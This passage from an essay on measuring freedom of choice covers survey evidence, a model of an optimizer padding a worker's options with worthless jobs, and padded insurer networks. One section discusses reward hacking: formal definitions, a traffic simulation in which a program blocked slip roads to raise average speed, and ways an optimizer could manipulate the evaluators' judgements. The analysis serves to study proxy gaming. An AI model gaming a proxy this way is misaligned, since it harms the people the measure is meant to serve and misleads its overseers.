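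Jones and Sugden, who proved a similar theorem in 1982, concluded instead that "the intrinsic value of freedom of choice" can mean either how well a set serves the various preferences a reasonable person might have, or whether the set calls for a significant act of choice. Gustafsson replies that the conditions should still hold for an overall value that combines the two. This is not convincing. Parity fails for the first meaning because a free policy serves every reasonable preference better than a costly one. Harmlessness fails for the second because adding the free policy makes the decision trivial. There is no reason to expect a combination of the two to satisfy both conditions.

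### Options that a weak will puts out of reach

All these views assume that an option is either in a person's set or not, but Cote argues that options can be more or less accessible. In Cote's example, Willy and Regina can each spend the evening working on job applications, logic problems or essays, or they can go drinking with friends. Both have resolved to work. Regina nearly always does what she resolves to do, and Willy hardly ever does. The counting rule gives them equal freedom, but Cote thinks Regina has more.

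Cote's remedy is to grade each option from 0 to 1 by the chance that the person would succeed in choosing it if they intended to, and then add up the grades. Regina scores about 4. If Willy can always go drinking but has only a 0.2 chance of carrying out each of his three plans to work, he scores 1.6. If his friends then leave town and each of those chances rises to 0.9, he loses the option of drinking but his score rises to 2.7, so grading options by accessibility can violate weak monotonicity.

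Worthless options can still tempt people. Cote describes two recovering cocaine addicts, Perseus and Cassandra, who are equally determined to stay clean. Perseus goes back to his old flat, where everything reminds him of the drug, while Cassandra moves to another part of town, a short drive from a dealer. Both could still buy cocaine, but Perseus has less control over whether he does. If no one with reasonable preferences would choose cocaine in their position, then cocaine is a worthless option, and its prominence has reduced Perseus's freedom by making better options harder to take.

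A critic might object that weakness of will comes from a person's own psychology, and that only other people can make someone unfree. Cote replies that other people often exploit the weakness, such as by waving a bag of cocaine under an addict's nose. The grades can also reflect outside obstacles. If someone locked in a room has time for only one guess at a padlock with 10,000 combinations, the option of leaving adds 0.0001 to their score, whereas a plain count would add either 1 or 0. Grading options this way would remove most of the reward for adding nominal ones.

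*Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020), a commentary on the proposal, points out an awkward consequence of the approach. A person with one fully accessible option, and therefore no choice at all, can count as freer than someone with several barely accessible ones. Five options with grades of 0.15 add up to only 0.75, while a single fully accessible option scores 1. The commentary also suggests that the idea applies beyond weakness of will, since money also affects how accessible options are.

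### How 4,902 people judged hospital menus

In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) used cases similar to philosophers' examples to test the intuitions of 4,902 people in Brazil, China, Colombia, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. In March 2021, participants read about two identical patients, Mr Green and Mr Yellow, who needed minor surgery and four days' recovery in hospital. Each man's insurance plan gave him a menu of hospitals. The surgery was equally good everywhere, but each hospital had separate percentage ratings for staff and comfort, so (80, 75) means 80% for staff and 75% for comfort.

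Each participant compared 15 pairs of hospital menus. For each pair, they said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which man had the better plan, all things considered. In seven pairs, one menu had all the hospitals on the other plus one more.

| Original menu | Hospital added | Larger menu gives more freedom (%) | Larger menu is the better plan (%) | Smaller menu is the better plan (%) |
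|---|---|---|---|---|
| (80, 75) | (71, 89) | 78.6 | 60.0 | 7.8 |
| (70, 90), (71, 89) | (80, 75) | 75.3 | 59.5 | 9.8 |
| (69, 91), (71, 89) | (70, 90) | 72.9 | 52.2 | 8.1 |
| (70, 90), (71, 89) | (68, 88) | 66.9 | 40.7 | 14.5 |
| (70, 90), (71, 89) | (60, 60) | 63.9 | 35.6 | 18.8 |
| (80, 75), (95, 95) | (71, 89) | 67.6 | 25.2 | 10.5 |
| (70, 90), (71, 89) | (20, 30) | 55.2 | 24.6 | 27.6 |

In the last four rows, the new hospital is worse on both ratings than one already on the menu, so it is worthless if only the ratings matter. Most people still said that it added freedom. Even for the very poor (20, 30) hospital, 55.2 per cent said so, while 29.9 per cent saw no difference and 14.9 per cent thought the smaller menu freer. When the new hospital, (70, 90), was almost identical to the two already on the menu, 72.9 per cent said that it added freedom, slightly fewer than the 75.3 per cent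 who said so of a hospital of a different kind.

But only 24.6 per cent thought the plan with the dreadful hospital was better, and 27.6 per cent preferred the plan without it. So more than half of those who thought the larger menu gave more freedom did not think it made the plan better. They seem to accept something like the compromise, that a worthless option adds freedom, but freedom of no value.

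Ferreira and colleagues then matched each person's answers to the closest of 23 ranking rules, allowing for random error. When judging freedom, 68 per cent of people fitted a rule based mainly on the size of the menu, including 38 per cent who fitted the plain counting rule. 3 per cent fitted a plural-preference rule. When judging which plan was better, 16 per cent fitted a size-based rule, and the largest group, 37 per cent, went mainly by the best hospital. Size-based rules were the most common for judging freedom in every country, ranging from 57 per cent in Japan and China to 81 per cent in Portugal.

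No-choice indifference had less support than counting would suggest. When one man's only hospital was rated (80, 80) and the other's was rated (60, 60), 55.0 per cent said the men were equally free. But 42.2 per cent thought the man with the better hospital had more freedom of choice, so a large minority shares Sen's view of *Cymbeline*.

Ferreira and colleagues also conclude that most people value freedom for its own sake. Their evidence is that, in 48 per cent of the cases where it was possible, people called one menu both freer and better overall when its best hospital was no better than the other menu's. The rate was 49 per cent for the menus with and without the (20, 30) hospital, and they argue that practical reasons such as a shorter journey could hardly explain it. But their definition also includes people who thought the smaller menu was freer. The 49 per cent comes to about 1,660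 people, and only about 1,200 in the whole survey called the larger menu the better plan, so at least 450 of the 1,660 must have considered the smaller menu both freer and better. Those people may value freedom, but they apparently did not value being able to choose a terrible hospital.

The survey is good evidence about how people use the phrase "freedom of choice" when they compare short lists. Respondents were judging imaginary patients, so their answers do not show what they would give up for a longer menu of their own. No menu had more than three hospitals, and a third option may seem to add freedom when a thirtieth would not. The questions may also have encouraged counting, because people could report on quality in two other answers and so had less reason to let it affect their answer about freedom. The order of the questions had some effect, as the plain counting rule fitted 42 per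 cent of those who answered the freedom question first and 34 per cent of those who first had to name the best hospital.

A majority can't settle what freedom is, because economists and philosophers want a concept that can guide policy and may have reasons to depart from ordinary usage. But the results count against the claim that saying a worthless option adds freedom is simply a misuse of the word. Foster suggests that counting options is natural for an observer who knows nothing about the person's preferences. That can't explain the results, because in many of the comparisons the ratings made the patients' preferences easy to guess, and the main results held when Ferreira and colleagues looked at those comparisons alone.

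### When people choose menus for themselves

Two of the economists behind the survey, Fabrice Le Lec and Benoît Tarroux, had earlier found what seems to be the opposite. Ferreira and colleagues report that in the pair's 2020 laboratory experiment, people valued a menu of consumer goods less than they valued its best item alone. This contradicts both the best-option rule, under which the two have equal value, and the idea that extra options are worth having for their own sake.

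The most likely explanation is that people feared making a mistake, which is reasonable given the errors people make on real insurance menus. The same worry may explain why more than a quarter of survey respondents preferred the plan without the worst hospital. People may also want to avoid temptation. The working-paper version, *Freedom Counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023), cites a 2018 experiment by Séverine Toussaert in which more than a quarter of participants preferred to remove tempting options from their own menus.

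The working paper adds that experiments like these do not directly test whether people care about freedom. People who shorten their own menu are exercising freedom, whereas Mr Green and Mr Yellow had to take what their insurers gave them. Someone who would rather not be offered the stale sandwiches at lunch, in case they pick one up by accident, can still object if the canteen makes that decision for them.

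## What a maximizer would add under each rule

People who disagree about whether a stale sandwich adds freedom can still agree that a canteen paid to raise its freedom score would add whatever raised the score most for the money. An official who measured freedom as most people did in the hospital survey by Ferreira and colleagues could add dreadful hospitals to every patient's options and truthfully report that, by that measure, patients were freer.

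Some rules create much more of this temptation than others, as a small model can show.

### A worker, a budget and a list of jobs

Suppose a worker has one job option, worth 5 on a scale of job quality. An optimizer has a budget of 12 to add jobs to the worker's option set from this list.

| Jobs on offer | Number | Worth of each | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good jobs, each of a different kind | 3 | 8 | 4 |
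| Near-copies of the present job | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Worthless jobs, each of a different kind | 30 | 0 | 0.5 |

The numbers are invented, but a vacancy that nobody wants usually costs less to create than a good one. The budget exactly covers the three good jobs, which most people would want the worker to get.

The optimizer looks for the largest value of

increase in score ÷ cost.

The maximizer compares whole bundles of options when the increase from adding an option depends on what is already in the set, or when choosing options one at a time would leave part of the budget unused. It then adds the bundle that raises the measure most within the budget.

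Under the counting rule, every job adds 1. Per unit of cost, a good job therefore adds 0.25, a near-copy adds 1, and a worthless job adds 2. The optimizer spends its whole budget on 24 worthless jobs, which raises the score from 1 to 25. The three good jobs would have raised it only to 4.

The damage is greater if the optimizer can also close jobs and recover their cost. Closing one good job recovers enough to open eight worthless ones, which raises the count by seven, so a worker who started with all three good jobs would lose them.

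### When counting does less harm

Under the counting rule, the optimizer buys the cheapest jobs first. If every job cost 4, it could afford three, and any three would score the same. Adding quality as a tie-breaker would then make it choose the three good jobs. At the original prices, it would buy 24 worthless jobs with or without the tie-breaker.

A fixed list of possible jobs also limits padding, because the worthless ones eventually run out. Adding all 30 worthless jobs costs 15, and adding the ten near-copies costs another 10. The worker gets a first good job only when the budget reaches 29, and all three when it reaches 37. But if anyone can invent another worthless job for 0.5, no budget is large enough to get the worker a good job.

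Capping the score limits the waste more directly. With a cap of four, the optimizer buys three worthless jobs for 1.5 and has no reason to buy anything else. If someone else then spends the remaining 10.5 on good jobs, that buys two, one fewer than the worker could have had without the padding. However, the cap doesn't give the optimizer any reason to prefer a good job.

The optimizer may care about the worker as well as the score. Suppose it gives weight λ to the count and 1 − λ to the worth of the new jobs, ignoring near-copies, which add nothing new. A good job then adds λ + 8(1 − λ) for a cost of 4, and a worthless job adds λ for a cost of 0.5. The worthless job adds more per unit of cost if λ is more than 8/15, or about 0.53. The worker gets three good jobs if λ is just below that point and none if it is just above.

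Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, study a similar mixture of motives. Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several aspects of quality, but an evaluator measures only some of them. The agent weights the unmeasured aspects at 1 − λ times their true value and gives the measured ones extra weight. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into an unmeasured aspect than would be ideal, and that the overall result is worse than the ideal for any λ between 0 and 1. They present this as an application of a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. In Wang and Huang's model, each extra unit of effort achieves less than the one before, so effort can shift gradually. The job example has no diminishing returns, so the optimizer switches all at once.

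### What the other rules buy

| Rule | What the optimizer buys | Cost | Score before and after | Good jobs gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 24 worthless jobs | 12 | 1 → 25 | 0 |
| Count capped at four | 3 worthless jobs | 1.5 | 1 → 4 | 0 |
| Counting distinct kinds | 24 worthless jobs | 12 | 1 → 25 | 0 |
| Counting weighted by worth | 10 near-copies | 10 | 5 → 55 | 0 |
| Best option | 1 good job | 4 | 5 → 8 | 1 |
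| Quality first, then count | 1 good job and 16 worthless jobs | 12 | best 5, count 1 → best 8, count 18 | 1 |
| Leximax | 3 good jobs | 12 | ranking only | 3 |
| Plural preferences, counting jobs covered | 3 good jobs | 12 | 41 → 44 | 3 |
| Counting jobs both worthwhile and distinct | 3 good jobs | 12 | 1 → 4 | 3 |

Counting distinct kinds removes the reward for near-copies but not for worthless jobs, since each worthless job is its own kind. Weighting by worth removes the reward for worthless jobs but still rewards near-copies, which add 5 to the score per unit of cost, while a good job adds only 2. Ten near-copies therefore give a score of 55, compared with 29 for the three good jobs.

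Under the best-option rule, the optimizer never pads the option set, but it also stops after adding one good job. A second job worth 8 would not improve on the first, so the optimizer leaves 8 of its budget unspent. It would even give up the worker's present job if keeping it cost anything. If the rule breaks ties by counting options, the optimizer spends the remaining 8 on 16 worthless jobs.

Leximax does better because no number of worthless jobs can make up for a worse second-best job. This also makes it rigid, since if a single job worth 8.1 were available for 12, the optimizer would buy it instead of three jobs worth 8 each. Leximax also ignores differences in kind, so it ranks three near-copies of one good job as high as three different jobs of the same value.

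The plural-preference row assumes four preferences, each of which puts a different job first, either the present one or one of the three good ones. All four rank the worthless jobs last and are indifferent between the present job and its copies. The score is the number of possible jobs that the set covers, as Foster proposed. The present job already covers 41 jobs (itself, its ten copies and the 30 worthless jobs), so only adding good jobs can raise the score.

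The last rule in the table counts a job only if it is worth at least 5 and differs in kind from the other jobs counted. It leads to the same purchase and doesn't require a list of preferences, but somebody has to set the threshold and sort the jobs into kinds.

Set inclusion is not in the table because it does not select a single bundle. It ranks the worker's set higher after any purchase, so it rewards padding. But it cannot compare 24 worthless jobs with three good ones, and it never ranks replacing a good job with eight worthless ones as an improvement. An optimizer limited to changes that set inclusion ranks as improvements can waste its budget, but it cannot remove any job from the worker's set.

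### Why distance measures favour outlandish jobs

Measures based on distance are more vulnerable to padding than a plain count. Jobs that people want tend to share features such as decent pay and tolerable conditions. A worthless job may have none of these features, which can put it far from every other job.

Suppose each near-copy is at a distance of 1 from the present job and from the other copies. The good jobs are 10 from each other and from the present job and its copies, and each worthless job is 20 from every other job. Under Weitzman's sum, a new job adds its distance from the nearest job already in the set. A good job adds 2.5 per unit of cost, a near-copy adds 1, and a worthless job adds 40. The optimizer buys 24 worthless jobs and scores 480, while the three good jobs would score 30. If the score is only the largest distance between two jobs, the optimizer buys one worthless job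 for 0.5 and stops.

Expected compromise, which is the average distance from each possible job to the nearest available one, depends on which jobs count as possible. If all 44 jobs count, the average starts at 14.5. Adding the 24 worthless jobs lowers it to 3.6, while adding the three good ones lowers it only to 13.9, so the maximizer adds the worthless jobs. If the list of possible jobs leaves out the worthless ones, the average starts at 2.9. Adding the three good jobs then lowers it to 0.7, and adding worthless jobs makes no difference. The maximizer now adds the good jobs, because whoever drew up the list has already decided which jobs matter.

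Weitzman devised his measure for conserving species and did not want planners to maximize diversity alone. In *What to Preserve*, he points out that people often want to save the whooping crane because it is beautiful or majestic. He regards such benefits as important but separate from diversity. His later index for deciding which species should board Noah's ark includes both:

R = (D + U) × ΔP ÷ C.

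In Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019), D is how distinctive a species is and U is its special utility beyond that. ΔP is how much a project would raise the species' chance of survival, and C is the project's cost.

This index would not protect the worker, because adding worth to distance lets a worthless job score highly if it is different enough from the others. Suppose that buying a job makes it certain to be available, so ΔP = 1, and that a unit of distance counts as much as a unit of worth. A good job then scores (10 + 8) ÷ 4 = 4.5, a near-copy 6 and a worthless job 40. Multiplying worth by distance instead gives a good job 20, a near-copy 5 and a worthless job 0. Noah has less need to multiply them, since nobody can produce very unusual new species for half a unit each.

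### Neutrality or resistance to padding

Here, a rule is neutral if replacing one option with another never changes the score. No neutral rule can favour good jobs. If a maximizer replaces a good job in any bundle with a worthless one that is not already there, the score stays the same and the bundle costs less. This applies to both plain and capped counts.

Strict monotonicity also gives the optimizer a reason to spend leftover money on padding. Even leximax has this fault. With a budget of 13.5, the optimizer would buy the three good jobs, one near-copy and one worthless job under leximax. That may be tolerable, since the good jobs come first.

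It is less tolerable when scores add up. Suppose a worthless option earns a share s of the credit for a good one. The optimizer prefers the worthless option whenever

s > cost of a worthless option ÷ cost of a good option.

In the job example, the right-hand side is one eighth. If worthless jobs cost 0.05 instead of 0.5, it falls to one eightieth. If a rule gives worthless options any positive credit, however small, a maximizer will favor them once they cost little enough. An additive rule can prevent this at all cost levels only by giving worthless options no credit, and then it is no longer strictly monotone.

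If a measure treats all options alike, a maximizer will spend money on adding the cheapest ones. To prevent this, the measure's designer must include a judgement about which options are worth having, such as Gustafsson's condition about dominated options.

The dilemma is less severe than it looks, because people need to agree on only a little to stop the worst padding. Those who hold the four preferences in the example can still disagree about which job is best, as long as they agree that nobody would take the worthless ones. A government could accept that much and remain neutral between engineering and teaching. Near-copies are harder to exclude, because people also have to agree about which differences matter.

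A defender of counting can also avoid the dilemma by not making the count a target. The count can describe how many jobs are open to a worker, while something else determines how the budget is spent. This position is consistent, but the defender can then no longer use the measure to decide what would make people freer at a given cost.

### How an optimizer could game the better rules

The rules that lead to the three good jobs depend on judgements, which an optimizer may be able to influence. Suppose the score counts every job that ranks first under some admitted preference, and the optimizer persuades the people who compile the list of preferences to admit eccentric ones. Each new preference ranks a different worthless job first, so that job now counts and still costs only 0.5.

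| Eccentric preferences admitted | Best purchase | Jobs that count, including the present one | Good jobs gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 good jobs | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 good jobs and 2 others | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 good job and 10 others | 12 | 1 |
| 18 | 18 others | 19 | 0 |

Adding two eccentrics to the list is enough to make the worker lose a good job. Foster's partial ranking is more robust because a larger number of gains cannot outweigh a loss. Once the eccentrics are on the list, it does not rank three good jobs against two good jobs and two strange ones, so it does not count the exchange as an improvement. However, it also no longer ranks the three good jobs as the best purchase.

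An optimizer can also manipulate judgements of similarity. Suppose it can give a near-copy of a job a new title and enough superficial changes to pass as a different kind of job. If the disguise uses 2 units of the budget, each disguised copy uses 3 in total, and four of them raise the score more than three good jobs do. The optimizer can add more copies if the disguise uses less of the budget.

A rule that depends on the worker's preferences gives the optimizer a reason to change them. The best-option rule left 8 of the budget unspent only because the worker's tastes were fixed. If advertising could make the worker fonder of the new job, the optimizer would spend the remaining money on advertising. If persuading the worker to love the present job cost less than 4, the optimizer might not buy the new one at all. Unlike the government in Costella's example of Bob, an optimizer can benefit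 from a change in tastes without taking an option away.

With the score that Fayard and colleagues propose, an optimizer could try to adjust the extra weight given to high values instead.

Counting has an advantage here because neither advertising nor an eccentric committee member changes the number of jobs. Someone can still game a count by splitting one job into several titles, but its weaknesses are easy to see. With a rule based on reasonable preferences, an outsider may find it hard to tell whether the list of preferences grew because somebody thought more carefully or wanted a higher score.

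### Can an imperfect score be safe?

Since every practical rule only approximates what people care about, it would help to know when an approximation is safe to maximize. Researchers have studied this question in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to obtain a numerical reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition. Let J₁ be the true value of a policy, meaning a complete plan of action, and J₂ its value according to a proxy, the substitute that the program maximizes. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

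J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Buying 24 worthless jobs and buying three good ones are two such policies when the proxy is a count.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a smaller version of the same problem, in which a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the clean rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, respectively, and the proxy counts clean rooms. The count is unhackable because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the count is hackable, because it is higher for the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) than for the kitchen alone.

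In general, a count is safe in this sense only if any k + 1 options are together worth at least as much as any other k. This condition becomes very hard to meet as the list grows. Suppose half of 44 jobs are equally good and the other half are equally mediocre. The count is then unhackable only if a good job is worth at most 22/21 times as much as a mediocre one, a difference of less than 5 per cent.

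Randomness makes the requirement even stricter. In the safe version of the robot example, cleaning the kitchen has a true value of 2 and a count of 1. Suppose the robot instead tosses a coin, cleaning the attic and bedroom on heads and only the attic on tails. The average count rises to 1.5, but the average true value falls to 1.75. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies includes all small random variations on some policy, a proxy is unhackable on that set only if it ranks all the policies the same way the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant.

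They also prove that a finite set of policies always has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in this theorem. The theorem fails if the policies differ along only one dimension, because any reward that is not constant must then rank them in the same order as the true reward or in reverse.

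The finite result applies to the worker's case because the optimizer buys whole jobs, but it offers little practical help. One safe proxy gives 1 point for buying exactly the three good jobs and 0 for anything else, but whoever writes it must already know what the optimizer should buy.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the analysis to a planner with the right goal but a mistaken model of what its actions will do. Rankings by the mistaken model and the true one conflict on almost any large set of policies, and for finite sets there is no counterpart to the earlier guarantee. Even a perfect measure of freedom would have this problem if the planner wrongly believed the worker could reach a job 200 kilometres away.

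These results show that conflicts exist, but not that an optimizer will find them. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. Under it, a dishwashing reward counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change but leave the dishes dirty, even though a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find that policy. Adding worthless jobs is more worrying because it is the easiest way to raise the score.

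Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define hacking relative to a base policy, such as the way people normally drive. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs if maximizing the proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy does. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times under normal driving. A program that maximized average speed made self-driving cars block the motorway slip roads. Traffic already on the motorway moved faster, while everybody waiting to join it stood still.

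Padding fits this definition well. Suppose each planner so far has added one, two or three jobs, all of them good. The number of jobs a worker has is then perfectly correlated with the jobs' total worth. An optimizer that buys 24 worthless jobs destroys the correlation and leaves the worker worse off than any of those planners did. Someone who compared only the worker's position before and after the purchase would miss this, because the worker still has the original job.

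Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalizing the program for departing from the base policy, and they prove a limit on how far the true reward can fall when it departs. The guarantee covers only programs that stick to actions the base policy sometimes takes, so it would not cover the first purchase of a worthless job, though a strong enough penalty would discourage that purchase. In the traffic simulation, the true reward was −2,280 under the base policy, −57,380 without a penalty and −1,150 with the most successful penalty. But they used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty, and a planner often cannot measure it.

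The penalty would also discourage an optimizer from offering a good job of a kind no planner had offered before. It protects the worker only if ordinary practice is reasonably good, which is doubtful in markets where firms already pad their menus.

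## How insurers pad choice, and what it costs the chooser

US health insurers have a reason to pad their networks, because regulators judge them partly by the number of doctors they list. A plan's network is the group of doctors who have a contract with the insurer. A typical plan covers only these doctors, or pays less for care from others. For a patient who needs a psychiatrist, the option set is the psychiatrists in the network who can see the patient.

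Most of the evidence below comes from two kinds of private plan that the government pays for. Medicare Advantage plans cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the federal programme for older and disabled people. Medicaid managed care plans cover people on low incomes.

### A minimum number of doctors

Both kinds of plan must meet network adequacy standards, which require enough doctors within reach of their members. The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) sets the Medicare standard by formula. In FindLaw's version of the regulation, a plan in a large city needs 0.14 psychiatrists for every 1,000 people it must be able to cover, or seven for 50,000 people. At least 90 per cent of the area's Medicare beneficiaries must also have a psychiatrist within 20 minutes and 10 miles.

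A rule that requires a plan to list at least seven psychiatrists is close to a capped count, which counts options only up to a limit. An eighth psychiatrist doesn't help the insurer comply unless they practice in an area the others don't cover, so the insurer has no reason to list hundreds. But if only four psychiatrists will take the plan's patients, the insurer can still reach the minimum by listing three who won't.

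The formula does not account for whether a psychiatrist has a free appointment. GAO, Congress's auditor, pointed out that the Medicare criteria also leave out how often a doctor practises at a given location. CMS has since capped waiting times for routine mental health appointments at 30 business days in Medicare Advantage and 10 in Medicaid managed care.

Insurers also supply the data used to review their networks. CMS's *Medicare Advantage and Section 1876 Cost Plan Network Adequacy Guidance* (2018) describes a review every three years in which each insurer uploads its own list of doctors and software compares the list with the criteria. The software may well count a retired psychiatrist if the insurer lists one.

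### Phoning the doctors on the list

Insurers must also publish a network directory for patients. Investigators test these directories with secret-shopper surveys, phoning the listed doctors and asking for an appointment as a patient would.

Arizona's insurance regulators phoned 580 mental health providers whom insurers had listed as accepting new patients. According to Radio Free's *State Regulators Know Health Insurance Directories Are Full of Wrong Information* (2024), a republished ProPublica investigation, 37 per cent of the calls did not lead to an appointment. ProPublica also reports that when the New York attorney general's staff phoned listed mental health providers, 86 per cent were unreachable, outside the network or closed to new patients.

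If each call has the same chance of success, a patient in Arizona would need between one and two calls on average to find someone, and a patient in New York about seven. Besides inflating the count, nominal options therefore take up the time of people looking for real ones, some of whom give up. ProPublica says that directory errors have led customers to postpone treatment, go without it or pay more for a doctor outside the network.

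*Many Medicare Advantage and Medicaid Managed Care Plans Have Limited Behavioral Health* (2025), a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), used billing records instead of phone calls to check the provider lists of 60 plans in ten counties. It counted a listed psychiatrist, psychologist or clinical social worker as inactive if they had treated no member of the plan during 2023. On average, 55 per cent of the providers listed by Medicare Advantage plans were inactive, as were 28 per cent of those listed by Medicaid plans. One Medicare Advantage plan listed 356 providers, of whom three had treated a member. In another plan only 24 of 272 were inactive, so it is possible to keep a list with few inactive providers.

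An inactive provider is not necessarily a nominal option, since a willing psychologist may have had no calls from that plan's members. The inspector general's staff therefore surveyed a random sample of inactive providers and got answers about 247 of them. They estimated that 72 per cent should not have been on the list at all:

- 46 per cent did not work at any of the listed locations.
- 21 per cent did not take the plan's patients.
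- 5 per cent had administrative jobs and saw no patients.

If that share is about right for Medicare Advantage alone, roughly 40 per cent of the mental health providers on those plans' lists should not have been there. The ten counties were not a random sample, so the figure may not hold elsewhere.

### Neglect or design

Much of this looks like bad record-keeping. One provider in the HHS inspector general's survey had left the listed clinic more than ten years earlier. Another had retired but was still listed at 19 practice addresses. A third had a contract with another plan owned by the same parent company and thought someone had copied her name across. The inspector general also cites a finding that doctors' practices have to update their details with an average of 20 insurers and other payers, each with its own system.

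The pattern of errors also fits neglect better than an attempt to satisfy the regulator. For years the Medicare standard counted psychiatrists but not psychologists or social workers, whom CMS added later. An insurer that kept inactive providers listed mainly to meet the standard would have had the most reason to keep psychiatrists. Yet psychiatrists were the least likely of the three to be inactive, though this is weak evidence because they may simply be in greater demand. Seven of the 40 Medicare Advantage plans listed no mental health providers in the county at all, which would be surprising if insurers were trying to raise their counts.

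Evidence from 2026 is harder to attribute to neglect alone. HHS OIG's *Inaccurate Medicaid Managed Care Network Lists May Compromise State Oversight* (2026) examined the lists of maternity providers that three large insurers sent to regulators in five states. About a quarter of the listed providers told investigators they were not in the network. *1 in 4 on maternal health managed Medicaid network lists*, a trade-press account from Becker's, gives the share as 35 per cent for Centene, 19 per cent for UnitedHealthcare and 18 per cent for Elevance. It adds that 77 per cent of the providers who were not in the network were also missing from the insurers' public directories.

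For these providers, the list that regulators relied on to judge the insurer was less accurate than the one patients saw. Deliberate padding could explain the difference, but so could an insurer keeping two databases and correcting only the one that patients complain about, and the figures can't show which happened.

Insurers may also know about errors and leave them in place. The New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures Sweeping Reforms Improving Access to Mental Health Care* (2026) announced a settlement with the insurer EmblemHealth, which agreed to pay $2.5 million in penalties, fees and costs. More than 80 per cent of the surveyed providers that EmblemHealth listed as accepting new patients were effectively unavailable. The company's own surveys had shown similar results, so it had the information it needed to see the problem, whatever its reasons for not fixing it.

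Claims of outright falsification appear mainly in whistleblowers' lawsuits. The Justice Department's *Medicare Advantage Organization And Former Chief Operating Officer To Pay $32.5 Million* describes a 2017 settlement with Freedom Health, a Florida insurer. The government alleged that the company had misrepresented its network in 2008 to expand into new counties. The settlement also covered allegations about inflated diagnosis codes, so the sum is a poor measure of what the network allegations were worth. Nobody established liability, and the law firm Nelson Hardiman reports that the company denied the allegations. Healthcare Dive describes another suit, in which a whistleblower alleged that Aetna won Medicaid contracts in Pennsylvania with a list of children's doctors that included people who had died, had retired or did not practice in that field.

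On this evidence, I think most ghost entries result from neglect. Deliberate padding is plausible in some cases but proven in none of these. But neglect also tends to pad the list, because removing a dead entry takes work and may put the insurer below the minimum, while leaving it in has little consequence if nobody checks. In New York, the attorney general's office found no evidence that the state's insurance regulators had fined any insurer for directory errors.

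### Checking that the options are real

The remedies are meant to make false entries more expensive than correct ones. EmblemHealth must correct an entry within two business days of learning it is wrong. It must also remove providers who have submitted no claims for 90 days, unless they confirm they still participate. If a member can't get a timely appointment in the network, the company must let them see an out-of-network provider at the in-network price.

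Congress has adopted a similar approach for Medicare Advantage. According to the Senate Finance Committee's summary of a 2026 law, insurers must keep accurate public directories from the 2028 plan year, report how accurate those directories are, and protect members from some of the cost of errors. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP 2026) says insurers must verify entries at least every 90 days.

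Billing records are a cheap way to find doctors who have retired, but they are a poor test of whether a new patient can get an appointment, because a psychiatrist with a full schedule still submits claims. In earlier work, the inspector general found that about 45 per cent of active mental health providers were taking no new Medicare or Medicaid patients. Of those who could take new patients, about 24 per cent reported waits of more than 30 days. Secret-shopper calls directly test whether patients can get appointments, and federal rules will require states to make them for Medicaid plans, though not before mid-2028.

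### When two plans count as one

Checking availability does not catch plans that are almost identical. For plan years 2011 to 2018, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, would not approve two plans from one insurer in the same area unless they had a meaningful difference. Insurers had been selling many plans that were hard to tell apart, and CMS wanted to make the choice easier.

CMS judged whether plans were different mainly by estimating what an average member would pay out of pocket under each. Two plans of the same type generally had to differ by at least $20 a month. This was a similarity rule in the style of Pattanaik and Xu, and as usual with such rules, it was hard to decide where to set the threshold. Widening the gap between two plans from $19 to $21 turned them from duplicates into distinct options, even if members cared much more about which hospitals each plan covered.

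CMS dropped the rule starting in 2019, partly because insurers were designing benefits to pass the test rather than to suit their members. An insurer with two good, similar plans could pass by making one of them worse.

By 2023, the average Medicare beneficiary could choose from 43 Medicare Advantage plans, more than twice as many as in 2018, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation. The end of the rule probably contributed, but the market was also profitable and drew in new insurers. CMS had begun to allow a wider range of extra benefits, so some of the new plans may have differed in ways that mattered, but the number of near-duplicates is not clear from the total.

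The federal marketplaces, where people buy their own insurance, also dropped a meaningful-difference rule for 2019. Regulators later capped the number of non-standard plans, and for 2025 an insurer could generally offer only two for each network type and level of cover in an area. A cap is easier to enforce than a test of similarity, but it applies equally to duplicates and to unusual plans that some people badly need.

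### Whether long menus do harm

Regulators who limit the number of plans often assume that too many options make people choose badly or not at all, which psychologists call choice overload. In the best-known experiment, published in 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in a grocery shop. When the table held six jams, 30 per cent of the shoppers who stopped bought one, compared with 3 per cent when it held 24.

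Later experiments often failed to find the effect. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 50 experiments with about 5,000 participants in total and found an average effect of almost zero. But the results varied widely, with more options making things worse in some experiments and better in others.

Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) tried to explain the variation in *Choice overload*, a meta-analysis of 99 results from about 7,200 participants. They found that large assortments were more likely to cause trouble under four conditions:

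- The options are hard to compare.
- The task itself is difficult, for instance because time is short.
- People are unsure what they want.
- They have to choose something and are not just browsing.

The two meta-analyses are compatible, since an effect can be real under some conditions and still average out to zero. Choosing health insurance seems to meet most of the four conditions. But many of the experiments used things like chocolates and jam, so they are only indirect evidence about a choice among 43 insurance plans.

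### Plans that are worse in every case

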